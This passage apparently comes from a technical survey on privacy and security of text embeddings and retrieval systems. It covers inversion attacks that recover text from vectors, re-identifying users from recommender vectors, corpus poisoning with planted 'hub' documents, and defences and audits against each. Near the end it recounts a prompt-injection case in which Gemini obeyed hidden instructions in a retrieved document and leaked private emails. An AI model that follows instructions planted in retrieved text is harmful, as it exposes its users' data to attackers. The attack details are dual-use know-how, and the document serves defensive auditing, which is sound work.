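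The 47.4% figure comes from 800 texts, so it has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once, and retraining could shift the results further. They therefore don't claim that OpenAI's vectors are inherently easier to invert than Mistral's. They didn't count how many names, numbers or personal attributes the attacks recovered.

These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The attack revised each guess at most five times and kept only one candidate, whereas the 92% result came from 50 rounds with several candidates. But the test provides little evidence about longer texts, such as full medical notes.

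### What an attacker must hold

Vec2text needs a separate attack model for each encoder, and each model must be trained on millions of texts paired with their vectors. An attacker who can query the encoder can produce these pairs. Elaasar and Lopes trained a model for OpenAI's encoder in about 62 hours on five graphics processors. Later methods need less training.

In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) trained a model to reconstruct texts from their own encoder's vectors. To attack another encoder, they used a few leaked pairs of texts and vectors to fit a linear map from its vectors to those of their own encoder. They measured success with ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 100 how many words two texts share in the same order. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored about 41 on two OpenAI encoders. With the same amount of data, Vec2text scored below 20 on the encoders they tested. With a single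 pair, ALGEN scored about 10, which Chen and colleagues call a partial success, but random vectors scored 7.

Other attacks need no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSInvert, which uses a general language model to search for texts whose embeddings are close to the target. It recovers the main meaning of the original text rather than the exact words. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes Zero2Text, a newer method of this kind that learns a map between two encoders' vectors during the attack.

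These attacks assume the attacker knows which encoder produced the vectors, or at least has some of its output. Raelijohn and colleagues show that a search system's results can reveal the encoder to an ordinary user. Different encoders return different documents for the same query, so an attacker who has the same public documents can compare the system's results with those of candidate encoders. In their test with 13 encoders and three documents per query, suitable queries identified the right one. The method recovers no text and works only if the right encoder is among the candidates.

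| Attack | Leaked text-vector pairs | Query access to the encoder | What the attacker learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vec2text | Millions, which the attacker can produce with the encoder | Yes | Often the exact text, if it is short |
| ALGEN | 1 to 1,000 | No | Part of the wording |
| ZSInvert | None | Yes | The main meaning |
| Zero2Text | None | Yes | A reconstruction of the text |
| Embedding inference | None | No, only to the search system | Which encoder the system uses |

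Except for embedding inference, all of these attacks also require the stolen vectors themselves.

### Matching items to a public catalogue

An attacker who has a list of what the vectors might represent doesn't have to generate text. Recommenders are vulnerable to this kind of attack because anyone can find lists of films, books and products. Beková and Alves tested how well such a list identifies the items behind a recommender's vectors.

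The experiment used descriptions of popular films from MovieLens and popular books from Goodreads, with or without titles, embedded by six widely used encoders. The attacker has a public catalogue and the same encoder, embeds each catalogue entry, and ranks the entries by cosine similarity to a leaked vector. In one version, the catalogue contains only titles. In another, it contains only descriptions written by a language model, so that the attacker can't succeed just by finding copied text. The table shows the range of mean reciprocal rank (MRR) across the six encoders with 1,000 candidates.

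| Leaked vectors represent | Attacker has | MRR, films | MRR, books |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Titles and descriptions | Titles | 0.95–1.00 | 0.73–0.95 |
| Titles and descriptions | Other descriptions | 0.73–0.81 | 0.60–0.93 |
| Descriptions | Titles | 0.78–0.92 | 0.45–0.69 |
| Descriptions | Other descriptions | 0.70–0.82 | 0.44–0.71 |

An MRR of 1.00 means the right film essentially always ranks first. A larger catalogue made the attack only slightly harder. With 5,000 films instead of 1,000, an attacker who had the titles reached an MRR of 0.91 to 0.99 against vectors of titles and descriptions.

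The attacker has to know which encoder produced the vectors, as in most inversion attacks. In a preliminary test, Beková and Alves trained one small network per candidate encoder to compress and reconstruct that encoder's vectors. The network trained on the right encoder's vectors reconstructed the leaked ones most accurately, so an attacker can use leaked vectors to identify which of several known encoders made them.

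### From items to people

A list of the films someone has watched can be private, even though the titles are public. Suppose a company shares its users' ratings with a contractor, replacing names with numbers and films with vectors. Anyone who identifies the films from their vectors can read each numbered user's history. If they also know a few of a particular person's ratings, perhaps from public reviews, they can look for that person among the numbered users.

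Beková and Alves give each candidate user $u$ a score:

$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \sum_{(j,r)\in A}\; \max_{i\,:\,r_{u,i}=r} S_{i,j}$$

$A$ is the set of ratings the attacker knows, each a film $j$ and a rating $r$. For each known rating, the attacker takes the highest cosine similarity $S_{i,j}$ between the vectors of film $j$ and any film $i$ that user $u$ also rated $r$. Suppose the attacker knows that someone gave one film five stars and another two. If user 17 gave five stars to a film with a similarity of 0.95 to the first, and two stars to a film with a similarity of 0.90 to the second, that user scores 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85. A user whose best matches are 0.60 and 0.55 scores 1.15, so user 17 is the likelier match. On MovieLens, the right user's rank improved rapidly as the number of known ratings grew, and a few were often enough.

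As a defence, Beková and Alves had a language model rewrite the descriptions without titles, actors, directors or other names, while keeping the general plot. This stopped most attackers who had only titles. For films, their MRR fell to between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the encoder and catalogue size. Attackers with descriptions still reached about 0.32 to 0.51. These figures may be somewhat high, because the same language model wrote both the attacker's descriptions and the disguised ones, which could make them more alike.

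The rewriting protected users less than it protected films. Attackers with descriptions could still identify users effectively, probably because several uncertain matches can combine into a clear one. The rewriting also increased the error in the recommender's predicted ratings and reduced the agreement between its rankings and users' own.

### Why overall similarity is the wrong measure

Inversion studies usually report how similar the reconstructions are to the originals. This says little about what an attacker learns. Take the sentence "Maria Keller was diagnosed with epilepsy in 2019" and two possible reconstructions:

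- "Marta Kessler was diagnosed with leukaemia in 2016"
- "Maria Keller: 2019 hospital file about her epilepsy"

Each has eight words, four of them in the original, so both have 50% word overlap. But the first gets the name, illness and year wrong, while the second gets all three right.

Cosine similarity between embeddings has the same problem. The second guess about Nabo Gass had a cosine of 0.99 with the target but gave the wrong day and town of birth. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case when they tested ZSInvert on noisy vectors from the GTE-base encoder. Its reconstructions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the originals but reproduced almost none of their wording. Vec2text recovered far more wording from clean vectors produced by the same encoder, with a lower cosine of 0.92. ZSInvert searches directly for a high cosine, so a high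 cosine is poor evidence that it has recovered the text.

BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in two texts, can also be misleading. Elaasar and Lopes report scores above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose and every encoder, even when the attack recovered only 8% or 9% of the texts exactly. These scores don't show whether the other texts had the right names and numbers.

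An audit should report how many names, numbers and diagnoses the attack recovers, separately for each range of text lengths. Few studies report results in nearly this much detail. Chen and colleagues measured how well ALGEN recovered several kinds of facts from OpenAI vectors. Its F1 score was 34 out of 100 for names of organisations, but only 15 for numbers and 14 for dates. They used only 200 test texts, so scores for the rarer kinds are uncertain. Vec2text recovered 89% of patients' names from notes cut to 32 tokens, but that rate may not hold for longer notes.

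An auditor can get such figures without risking real people's data by putting invented facts into realistic texts of the lengths that the system stores. The auditor should also run the attack on vectors that belong to other texts. If the attack produces a common illness as often from the wrong vector as from the right one, those matches are only guesses. The auditor should count near misses, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson", separately, since they may be enough to identify someone.

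### Noise works until the attacker expects it

The simplest technical defence is to add a small random number to each entry of a vector before storing or sharing it. Morris and colleagues tested this on GTR-base. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered NDCG@10 by about 2% on average across a range of search tests. It reduced vec2text's BLEU score, which measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, to 13% of its original value. With ten times as much noise, search stopped working, and NDCG@10 on MS MARCO fell from 0.647 to 0.000.

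But this attack had been trained on clean vectors. Morris and colleagues warned that an attacker who trained with noise might do better, and Wang and colleagues confirmed it. They studied a service that adds fresh noise every time it embeds a text. Let $z$ be the clean vector of the hidden text and $z'$ that of the attacker's guess. The attacker sees both only with noise, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, so the difference that should guide the next revision is

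$$(z+\varepsilon_1)-(z'+\varepsilon_2) = (z-z') + (\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)$$

As the guess improves, $z-z'$ shrinks but the noise doesn't. For vectors of 768 numbers with noise of 0.01, the combined noise from both vectors has a length of about 0.39, which can obscure the remaining difference. Training vec2text on noisy vectors therefore helped only a little. Wang and colleagues added a network, trained without clean vectors, that removes some of the noise, and applied it to both vectors being compared. The table shows BLEU scores out of 100.

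| Setting | GTR-base | GTE-base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| Noise, attack trained on clean vectors | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| Noise, attack trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| Noise, attack that removes noise | 48.8 | 31.5 |

On GTR-base, the adapted attack regained 78% of the noise-free score. When Wang and colleagues doubled the noise without retraining the attack, it still scored 39.7. Length protected texts better than noise did. On news texts averaging 61 tokens, vec2text scored only 10.2 even without noise, and the adapted attack scored 7.9 with noise.

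Stronger noise may stop such attacks but is also likely to make the vectors less useful. When Chen and colleagues added noise of 0.05 to OpenAI vectors, ALGEN's ROUGE-L fell from 38 to 21, but the accuracy of a classifier that used the vectors also fell, from 74.5% to 49.5%. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) proposes adding more noise to the vector entries that reveal a chosen kind of sensitive information and less to the others. This could keep the vectors more useful, but someone must decide in advance what is sensitive.

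Two of the defences Chen and colleagues tested use differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much a released result reveals about any one input. Both lowered ROUGE-L on OpenAI vectors to between 11 and 13, about what random vectors achieved, and at the weakest setting the classifier's accuracy hardly changed. The team concludes that none of the defences it tested works, but the results for these two are better than that suggests. The vectors still contained information, since the classifier could use them, and an attack designed for this defence might recover more of it. The team also didn't test how the defence affects search.

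### Other ways to change the vectors

Storing each entry as one of 256 values, known as 8-bit quantization, also saves space. Seputis and colleagues found that it lowered vec2text's BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0 on one dataset and left NDCG@10 at 0.281. On another dataset, of short questions, BLEU fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. The large drops are surprising because rounding probably moves each entry by less than 0.001, much less than noise of 0.01 does. The team acknowledges that the defence might fail against an attacker who trained on rounded vectors, since this attack was trained on unrounded ones.

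*Transform Before You Query* (2025) describes a method that changes vectors before sending them to a search service. It cut Vec2text's ROUGE-L from 77 to between 18 and 22, and lowered Recall@300, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top 300 results, by about 1%. An attacker who has some of the changed vectors and their texts might still learn to reverse the change. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the entries of OpenAI vectors into a secret order, ALGEN's ROUGE-L fell only from 38 to 34, because a linear map can undo a fixed reordering. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that multiplying vectors by a secret number doesn't protect them, since an attacker can rescale them all to length 1.

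### Restricting access

Morris and colleagues conclude that vectors need the same protection as the texts behind them. Limiting who can read the vectors doesn't change them, so it doesn't make search results worse. But a company can no longer assume that an outside search host or contractor learns nothing from the vectors, and has to trust them with the vectors as it would with the texts.

Restricting access to the encoder is harder because many systems use the same few encoders, which anyone can download or pay to use. ALGEN doesn't need to query the encoder if some pairs of texts and vectors have leaked. A search service can try to hide which encoder it uses by returning only documents above a minimum similarity to the query. Raelijohn and colleagues found that a minimum of 0.6 reduced the number of generated questions that revealed the encoder from 1,249 to 194, out of 7,433. It also lowered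 the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top 1,000 results, from 97% to 82% with the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and from 54% to 2% with LaBSE. The share didn't change with e5-large-v2, but nearly every document still passed the minimum, so the minimum probably hid very little.

Elaasar and Lopes recommend that rules about how long to keep vectors also match the sensitivity of the texts. If a service deletes a user's message but keeps its vector, someone may still be able to recover the message. The service and any outside host should therefore delete both.

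## How planted documents capture results, and how to test for it

An outsider who can add documents to a collection may be able to change what other people find, even without access to the stored vectors. Wikipedia, Reddit and many shopping sites let outsiders add text. In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds a document whose embedding is close to the embeddings of certain queries, so that the retriever returns it for those queries. If the retriever returns a document for unusually many queries, researchers call its vector a hub.

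### Why one vector can be close to many queries

A planted document's vector can score well on thousands of unrelated questions, even though no document can be about all of them. It only has to be closer to each query than the genuine documents are, and those are often not very close.

Take $n$ query vectors of length 1, and suppose that any two of them have a cosine of $c$. The planted vector that does best on average points in the direction of their sum, $s$. The squared length of $s$ is the total of all the dot products among the queries. There are $n$ products of a query with itself, each equal to 1, and $n(n-1)$ products of a query with a different one, each equal to $c$. The dot product of a single query $q_i$ with $s$ is $1+(n-1)c$, so the cosine is

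$$\cos(q_i,s) = \frac{1+(n-1)c}{\sqrt{n+n(n-1)c}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

If $c$ is 0.5, this gives 0.87 for two queries, 0.74 for ten and 0.71 for a hundred. Adding more queries barely lowers the value further, because it approaches $\sqrt{c}$, which is also about 0.71. If the best genuine document for each query has a cosine of 0.65, a planted document at the centre would outrank it for every query, however many queries there are. Since 0.65² is about 0.42, this works for large numbers of queries whenever $c$ is above 0.42.

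Some pairs of real queries are more similar than others. If $c$ is the average similarity over all pairs, the formula still gives the planted vector's average cosine, but unusual queries lie further from the centre, and other documents may outrank the planted one for those queries.

An attacker can aim at one question, at a topic or at all queries. The more alike the queries are, the closer a single vector can get to them, as these made-up values of $c$ show:

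| Queries the attacker aims at | Average cosine between queries | Average cosine of the best planted vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewordings of one question | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Questions on one topic | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| All queries | 0.2 | 0.45 |

Even an average cosine of about 0.45 can be enough to capture results. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, studied ImageBind, an encoder that puts images and captions in one space. The average cosine between captions was 0.219, so the formula predicts 0.47 for a vector at their centre, and the team measured 0.454. Images had an average cosine of only 0.311 with their own captions. The team then altered ordinary images slightly to move their vectors towards the centre of the captions, and these images reached an average cosine of 0.392 with the captions. A single altered image ranked first for more than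 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, although the team had used only 100 captions to make it. The most successful unaltered image ranked first for 102.

These figures probably overstate the danger for text search. ImageBind places images and captions in separate regions, so even correct matches have low cosine similarity and a hub can easily outrank them. When the queries were also images, searched against a collection of just 200 images, the altered image ranked first for only 5.5% of queries but reached the top ten for 87.7%.

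Auditors can also use the formula for a quick first check. They can compute the average cosine between logged queries, take its square root, and compare the result with the score of the documents currently ranked kth. If the square root is higher, a vector exists that would reach the top k for a typical query. This doesn't prove that an attack would work, because the attacker also needs a text that the encoder maps to that vector. Unlike an image, which allows many tiny changes, a text can only change by whole tokens, so some positions are hard to reach.

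### How vulnerable text retrievers are

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, an early study of text retrieval, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) made 50-token passages to match one set of questions, added them to a collection, and tested the retriever on other questions. An attack succeeded on a question if at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results. Ten passages fooled Contriever, which is trained without labelled questions, on 98.1% of questions typed into Google, in a collection of 2.7 million passages, and on 92.2% of MS MARCO queries, in a collection of 8.8 million. Fifty passages made for the Google questions also fooled Contriever on 94.1% of questions about finance, in a different collection.

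Retrievers trained on labelled questions were harder to attack. With ten planted passages, the attack succeeded on 3.8% of the Google questions against a version of Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, and on 14.7% against ANCE. With 500 passages, it succeeded on at least half of the questions against every dense retriever. It never succeeded against BM25, even when the team made passages specifically for it.

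Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, largely confirmed these results. Their figures for ten passages against Contriever were 97.2% and 92.1%. Their results differed sharply for a version of Contriever with further training on MS MARCO, where a single passage succeeded on 48.4% of the Google questions, compared with 0.5% in the original study. They suspect a typing error in the original but got no reply when they asked. They also cut the time needed to make one passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. The attack worked less well on more recent retrievers.

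In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) attacked eight retrievers with 50 planted passages each. Six of the retrievers build on large language models, while Contriever and BGE-M3 use older, smaller designs. The table shows the percentage of unseen questions for which a planted passage reached the top 20 results. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents.

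| Retriever | Google questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Contriever is an outlier partly because it ranks by dot product, which lets an attacker gain from a vector's length as well as its direction, so it is a poor guide to how other retrievers will behave. Building a retriever on a language model doesn't guarantee safety either, since Linq, which is built on one, failed on 43.8% of HotpotQA questions. Size seems to help within one family, as the smallest Qwen3 model failed on 25.1% of those questions and the largest on 11.0%. Nobody knows why GTE resisted completely, because its developers haven't published the details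 of its training.

In these tests, the attacker had full access to the retriever's weights. When Li and colleagues moved passages made for one retriever into another's collection, the second retriever returned them for fewer than 1% of questions. This held for every pair of retrievers. Keeping the encoder secret may therefore help, but Raelijohn and colleagues showed that attackers can often find out which encoder a system uses. An attacker could also train an imitation of a secret retriever and make passages for that, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

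A low score also depends on how strong the attack was. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, observe that research on corpus poisoning mostly uses weaker search methods than research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that make chatbots break their rules. They adapted a jailbreak method that needs no access to a model's internals and used it to successfully attack an OpenAI encoder. The zeros for GTE therefore show that it resists one kind of attack, and an auditor should try a stronger one before relying on them.

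### From being retrieved to changing the answer

A planted document can reach the top 20 and still have no effect on a RAG system that passes only five documents to the language model. Even if the model receives the document, the document may not affect its answer. The document also has to contain something harmful, which makes it harder to get retrieved. When Zhong and colleagues required every passage to open with a fixed false claim about the government, the success rate against Contriever fell from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten passages and from 84.2% to 11.7% with one.

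Most production systems also include two steps that these tests leave out. First, they split each document into chunks and embed each chunk separately. Then, after retrieval, a reranker, a slower network that takes the question and a chunk together, reorders the candidates. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how both steps affect attacks meant to make the system give a particular wrong answer to a particular question. They tested six language models on three sets of questions.

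| Attack | Retriever only | With splitting and reranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three earlier attacks | 84–96% | 12–37% |
| Attack adapted to both steps | 90–96% | 89–96% |

The earlier attacks fail because splitting separates the parts of the document that work together. Nie and colleagues divided the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole document's similarity to it. With chunks of 128 characters, the typical ratio for the earlier attacks was 0.30 to 0.34. In their tests, a chunk needed a ratio of about 0.70 to get past the reranker reliably. The reranker also prefers passages that make sense and answer the question, and text made only to match a vector often doesn't.

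The adapted attack writes documents whose parts each work alone, and its typical ratio was 0.81. Chunks of 128 characters weakened it somewhat, but it still succeeded on 80 to 86% of questions when the system embedded each chunk alone, and on 70 to 77% when the system processed the whole document before splitting it. Splitting and reranking therefore protect against attackers who haven't planned for them, but an auditor who tests only with older attacks may overestimate that protection.

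These success rates count responses that match the attacker's answer, and some of those responses may also contain the correct one. In one test with GPT-4o and no reranker, an earlier attack succeeded on 88.2% of questions, while 32.6% of responses contained the correct answer. The figures total 120.8%, so at least 20.8% of responses counted as both. A reader might notice the contradiction in these responses, so auditors should count them separately from responses that give only the false claim.

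### Counting how often each document comes back

The simplest test for hubs is to run thousands of queries on a copy of the system and count how often each document appears in the top k. The auditor doesn't need to know how the attacker made the hubs. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner that does this, and reports that hubs appear for 20 to 50% of queries or more, compared with an expected 2 to 5% for normal documents.

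The rate at which a document normally appears in search results depends heavily on the size of the collection. If every query returns 20 documents, the average document in a collection of 5,000 appears for 20 / 5,000 = 0.4% of queries. In a collection of a million, the figure is 0.002%. An auditor should therefore calculate the normal rate for each collection rather than rely on a fixed limit such as 5%.

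The scanner compares each document's rate $h_d$ with the median rate:

$$z_d = \frac{h_d - \mathrm{median}(h)}{\mathrm{MAD}(h)}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the rates from their own median. A few extreme hubs hardly change the median or the MAD, whereas they would inflate a mean and standard deviation, making the hubs look less unusual. The formula needs enough queries to work. Ten thousand queries with 20 results each can return at most 200,000 different documents, so in a collection of a million, at least 80% never appear. The median and the MAD are then both zero, and the auditor has to set a minimum value for the MAD or rank documents by their rates instead.

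The scanner also measures how evenly a document's appearances spread across topics, from 0 for a single topic to 1 for an even spread. Hubs aimed at all queries scored 0.92. Including this signal raised the share of hubs found by 10 to 20 percentage points in one test. Another signal is whether a document keeps appearing after the tester adds a little noise to the queries.

Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 images. The ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. In a collection of financial texts, the five planted hubs had the five highest scores. Detection became harder when planted items made up more of the collection, because they changed what looked normal. When hubs made up at most 2% of a collection, the basic count separated them perfectly from normal items, with an AUC of 1.00 in all five collections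 tested. At 30%, the average AUC was 0.82, and for computer code it was only 0.62.

The team scanned a million MS MARCO passages to see how many false alarms a clean collection produces. Reviewing the top 0.1% would mean reading 1,000 harmless passages. But all of these scored below 10, so a threshold of 10 would have removed every false alarm and still caught the planted hubs in the other tests, which scored 13 to 17. This comparison may be too favourable, because the clean scores and the hub scores come from different collections. The team also calculated the planted vectors directly rather than writing texts that an encoder would place there. Hubs made from real texts would probably be less extreme, which would make them less effective but also harder to spot.

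The scan runs before launch, so it doesn't slow down searches. Habler and colleagues didn't test it against attackers who know about it. Such an attacker could spread the effect over several documents that are each retrieved less often, and the team acknowledges that the scan may miss documents with low retrieval rates.

### Why a hub on one topic escapes the count

Suppose 100 of an auditor's 10,000 test queries are about vaccines, and the search returns a planted document for all 100 and for nothing else. Everyone who asks about vaccines sees the document, but its overall rate is only 1%. A harmless general page returned for 300 assorted queries has a rate of 3%, so it looks more suspicious.

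Habler and colleagues tested this with ten planted hubs that each targeted a topic, in a collection that also contained 15 harmless hubs. When they reviewed the ten documents with the highest overall scores, they found only harmless hubs. When they used only queries from the targeted topic, they found every planted hub. The planted hubs had also scored high overall (AUC 0.995), but not high enough to reach the top ten.

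A real auditor doesn't know which topic an attacker has chosen, so they have to repeat the count for each one. With 50 topics and ten documents to review in each, that makes 500. Someone has to read them, because some will be false alarms. A good introductory article on vaccines, for example, should also come back for many questions about vaccines. It makes sense to begin with topics where a false answer could hurt people or make money for an attacker, such as medicine and finance.

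Automatic corrections for hubs have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested one that lowers an item's score if the item is similar to many typical queries. It cut the share of queries for which a general hub ranked first from 85.1% to 0% and slightly improved ordinary search. But hubs aimed at a group of similar captions still ranked first for 95.3% of them, down from 100%. Few of the typical queries belonged to the targeted group, so the correction barely lowered these hubs' scores. The correction also requires new calculations whenever the collection changes. With a faster version, the general hub reached the top ten for 45.2% of queries, compared with 12.2% with the full version.

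Hubs aimed at queries that share only a word are weaker, and ranked first for just 28.6% of their targets even without correction. Captions that share a word can describe very different scenes, so their vectors point in different directions and no single vector is close to all of them. This follows from the formula, where a lower $c$ means a lower cosine for the planted vector.

### Embedding fragments and hiding words

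A retriever can compute its scores in a way that makes planted text less effective, instead of looking for suspicious documents. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) propose two such methods in *RAGPart & RAGMask*. An auditor can run either one alongside the normal retriever and examine the documents whose ranks change most.

RAGPart relies on the fact that a fragment of a genuine document usually has an embedding similar to that of the whole. It works in four steps:

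1. Cut each document into $N$ fragments and embed each one.
2. For every possible choice of $k$ fragments, average their embeddings.
3. Search once with each set of averages.
4. Return the documents that appear in the most result lists.

A document with five fragments has ten possible sets of three, and the average of each set gets one vote. If an attacker's text is in two of the five fragments, nine of the ten sets include at least one planted fragment, but only three include both. If one planted fragment is too weak to win a vote but two are enough, the document gets only three of the ten votes. If the retriever instead joined the three fragments into one text before embedding it, one planted fragment might be enough, and the document could get nine votes. The protection fails if the attacker's text is in three of the five fragments, because seven of the ten sets then include at least two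 planted fragments.

RAGMask checks only the top candidates for each query. It hides a few tokens of a document at a time and recomputes the document's similarity to the query. Suppose the similarity is 0.80 and the allowed drop is 0.10. If hiding one phrase lowers the similarity to 0.60, RAGMask leaves that phrase out when it ranks the candidates again. The idea is that a planted document often owes its rank to a few tokens, while a genuine document's relevance is spread over its text. A genuine document that answers a question with a single name could also lose that name, so the method can harm good results.

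Averaged over four retrievers, both methods lowered the success rate of all four attacks that Pathmanathan and colleagues tried. RAGPart lowered it slightly more, but RAGMask found more of the right documents when there was no attack. With the settings above, RAGPart needs ten vectors per document and ten searches per query. RAGMask needs no extra storage, but hiding ten tokens at a time in 20 candidates of 200 tokens each takes 400 extra encoder runs per query.

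The team also tested an older check, which flags text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model rates as improbable. Clean documents had a perplexity of 143. Documents with added strings of tokens optimised against the retriever ANCE reached 5,726 on the Google questions, so they were easy to catch. But documents that repeated the question had a perplexity of 119, and those that a language model had rewritten to match it had 74, so both looked more natural than the clean documents.

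Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that an attacker who knew about RAGPart would need fragments with unusually long vectors, which are hard to make and easy to detect, but they didn't test such an attacker. Nie and colleagues' adapted attack suggests another way around RAGPart. It makes every part of a document effective on its own, while RAGPart assumes that most fragments are clean. Neither study tested this attack against RAGPart.

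Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither RAGPart nor RAGMask can stop a document that answers the question directly but wrongly. Such a document really is about the question, so it scores as similar without any trick. A retriever measures whether a text is relevant, so a separate step has to check whether it is true.

### Reranking and filtering after retrieval

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, look for planted passages by checking whether their scores depend on something fragile. For each query and candidate, ProGRank runs the encoder about 20 times while randomly switching off some of the passage's tokens or parts of the network. Each time, it computes the gradient $g_r$ of the similarity score for a few of the encoder's weights. If a score depends on a few special tokens, the gradient should change whenever one of them disappears. One of the two measures of this is

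$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\left\| \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r \right\|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \|g_r\|^2}}$$

where $R$ is the number of runs. If all the gradients are the same, the value is 1. If two runs give gradients of equal length at right angles, it is 0.71, and if they point in opposite directions, it is 0. Passages with low values lose points, mainly if they would otherwise rank near the top.

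Yin and colleagues compared ProGRank with three other defences. GRADA reranks passages using a graph. GMTP filters out passages whose key words have low probability under a language model. RAGuard repeatedly leaves out one passage and checks the answer. Attack success is the share of answers in which a language model judged that the attacker's false claim prevailed. It is averaged over three attacks, and the range covers three datasets. The last column gives answer quality on HotpotQA without any attack, where 1 is perfect.

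| Defence | Attack success | Seconds per question | Answer quality without attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.76–0.91 | – | 0.44 |
| GRADA | 0.03–0.08 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| GMTP | 0.02–0.09 | 14.60 | 0.30 |
| RAGuard | 0.31–0.39 | 118.17 | 0.43 |
| ProGRank | 0.00 | 4.73 | 0.30 |

ProGRank stopped every attack in this test, but it cut answer quality on HotpotQA by almost a third when there was no attack. The loss was smaller on MS MARCO, and quality appeared to improve on the Google questions. ProGRank also took almost five seconds per question, which is too slow for most search pages but not for a scan before launch. RAGuard barely affected normal answers, but it let through about a third of the attacks and took almost two minutes.

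When the attacker knew about ProGRank and tried to evade it, the attacker's success rate rose only to between 0.016 and 0.034. This result is encouraging, and few other retrieval defences have been tested against an informed attacker. But each question had only 50 clean passages, whereas a live retriever searches millions. The final test also used only about 80 questions per dataset, so a true success rate of a few per cent could have shown up as zero. Yin and colleagues didn't report how well the other three defences would work against attackers who knew about them.

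Other evidence suggests that a new attack can make a defence much less effective. Nie and colleagues ran their adapted attack against four defences that filter the retrieved passages or change how the language model uses them. It still succeeded on 65 to 86% of questions, although they had designed it only to survive splitting and reranking. They didn't test ProGRank. An auditor should therefore test each defence on the actual system, with at least one attack that its developers didn't use.

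### Attacks on deployed systems

Habler and colleagues describe two cases in which security companies showed that a single document can mislead a commercial assistant. Zenity Labs got Microsoft 365 Copilot to answer questions confidently with false facts from one crafted document. Noma Security placed hidden instructions in a shared Google document. When Google's Gemini search retrieved it, the model followed the instructions and leaked private emails and documents, without the victim clicking on anything. Both companies were testing the products and, according to Habler and colleagues, disclosed the weaknesses.

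The Gemini attack worked because the language model followed instructions in text it retrieved. The document had to be relevant enough to be retrieved, but its instructions caused the harm, not an unusual position among the embeddings. The Copilot attack relied on false content, and nothing in Habler and colleagues' account suggests that the attacker optimised a vector. Neither case is therefore evidence that attackers have used embedding hubs against a live product. For recommenders, Li and colleagues' 2025 reproduction describes malicious product descriptions as a fairly common form of corpus poisoning, but cites no particular incident.

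A hub count could easily miss documents like these, because a document aimed at a few questions doesn't need to appear in many search results. To test for the Copilot attack, an auditor can add a document containing a harmless false claim to a copy of the collection, then ask about the claim in several ways. For the Gemini attack, the added document can contain a harmless instruction, such as to end the answer with a certain word. In each test, the auditor should record separately whether the retriever returned the document and whether the answer changed, since a better retriever can't fix a language model that follows any instruction in the text it's given.

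## Splitting text embeddings into named parts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets an auditor examine an embedding without choosing in advance what to look for. Probing requires labels for the attribute being tested, and a search for planted documents works best if the auditor guesses the attacker's topic. An SAE rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and a language model reads texts in which each direction is strong and gives the direction a name. If the names are right, the auditor gets a list of what the embedding encodes about a text and can see which entries moved the text up the ranking.

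### More concepts than coordinates

A vector of 768 numbers allows only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but web pages cover many thousands of topics. According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks store more concepts than this by using directions that overlap.

Suppose a vector with two coordinates has to store three concepts, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A text about only the first concept has the vector (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the positive value identifies the concept. A text about the first two has the vector (0.5, 0.87), with dot products of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the positive values still identify the right concepts. But a text about all three has the vector (0, 0), so every dot product is 0 and none of the concepts can be detected. Superposition therefore works only if each text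 involves few of the concepts.

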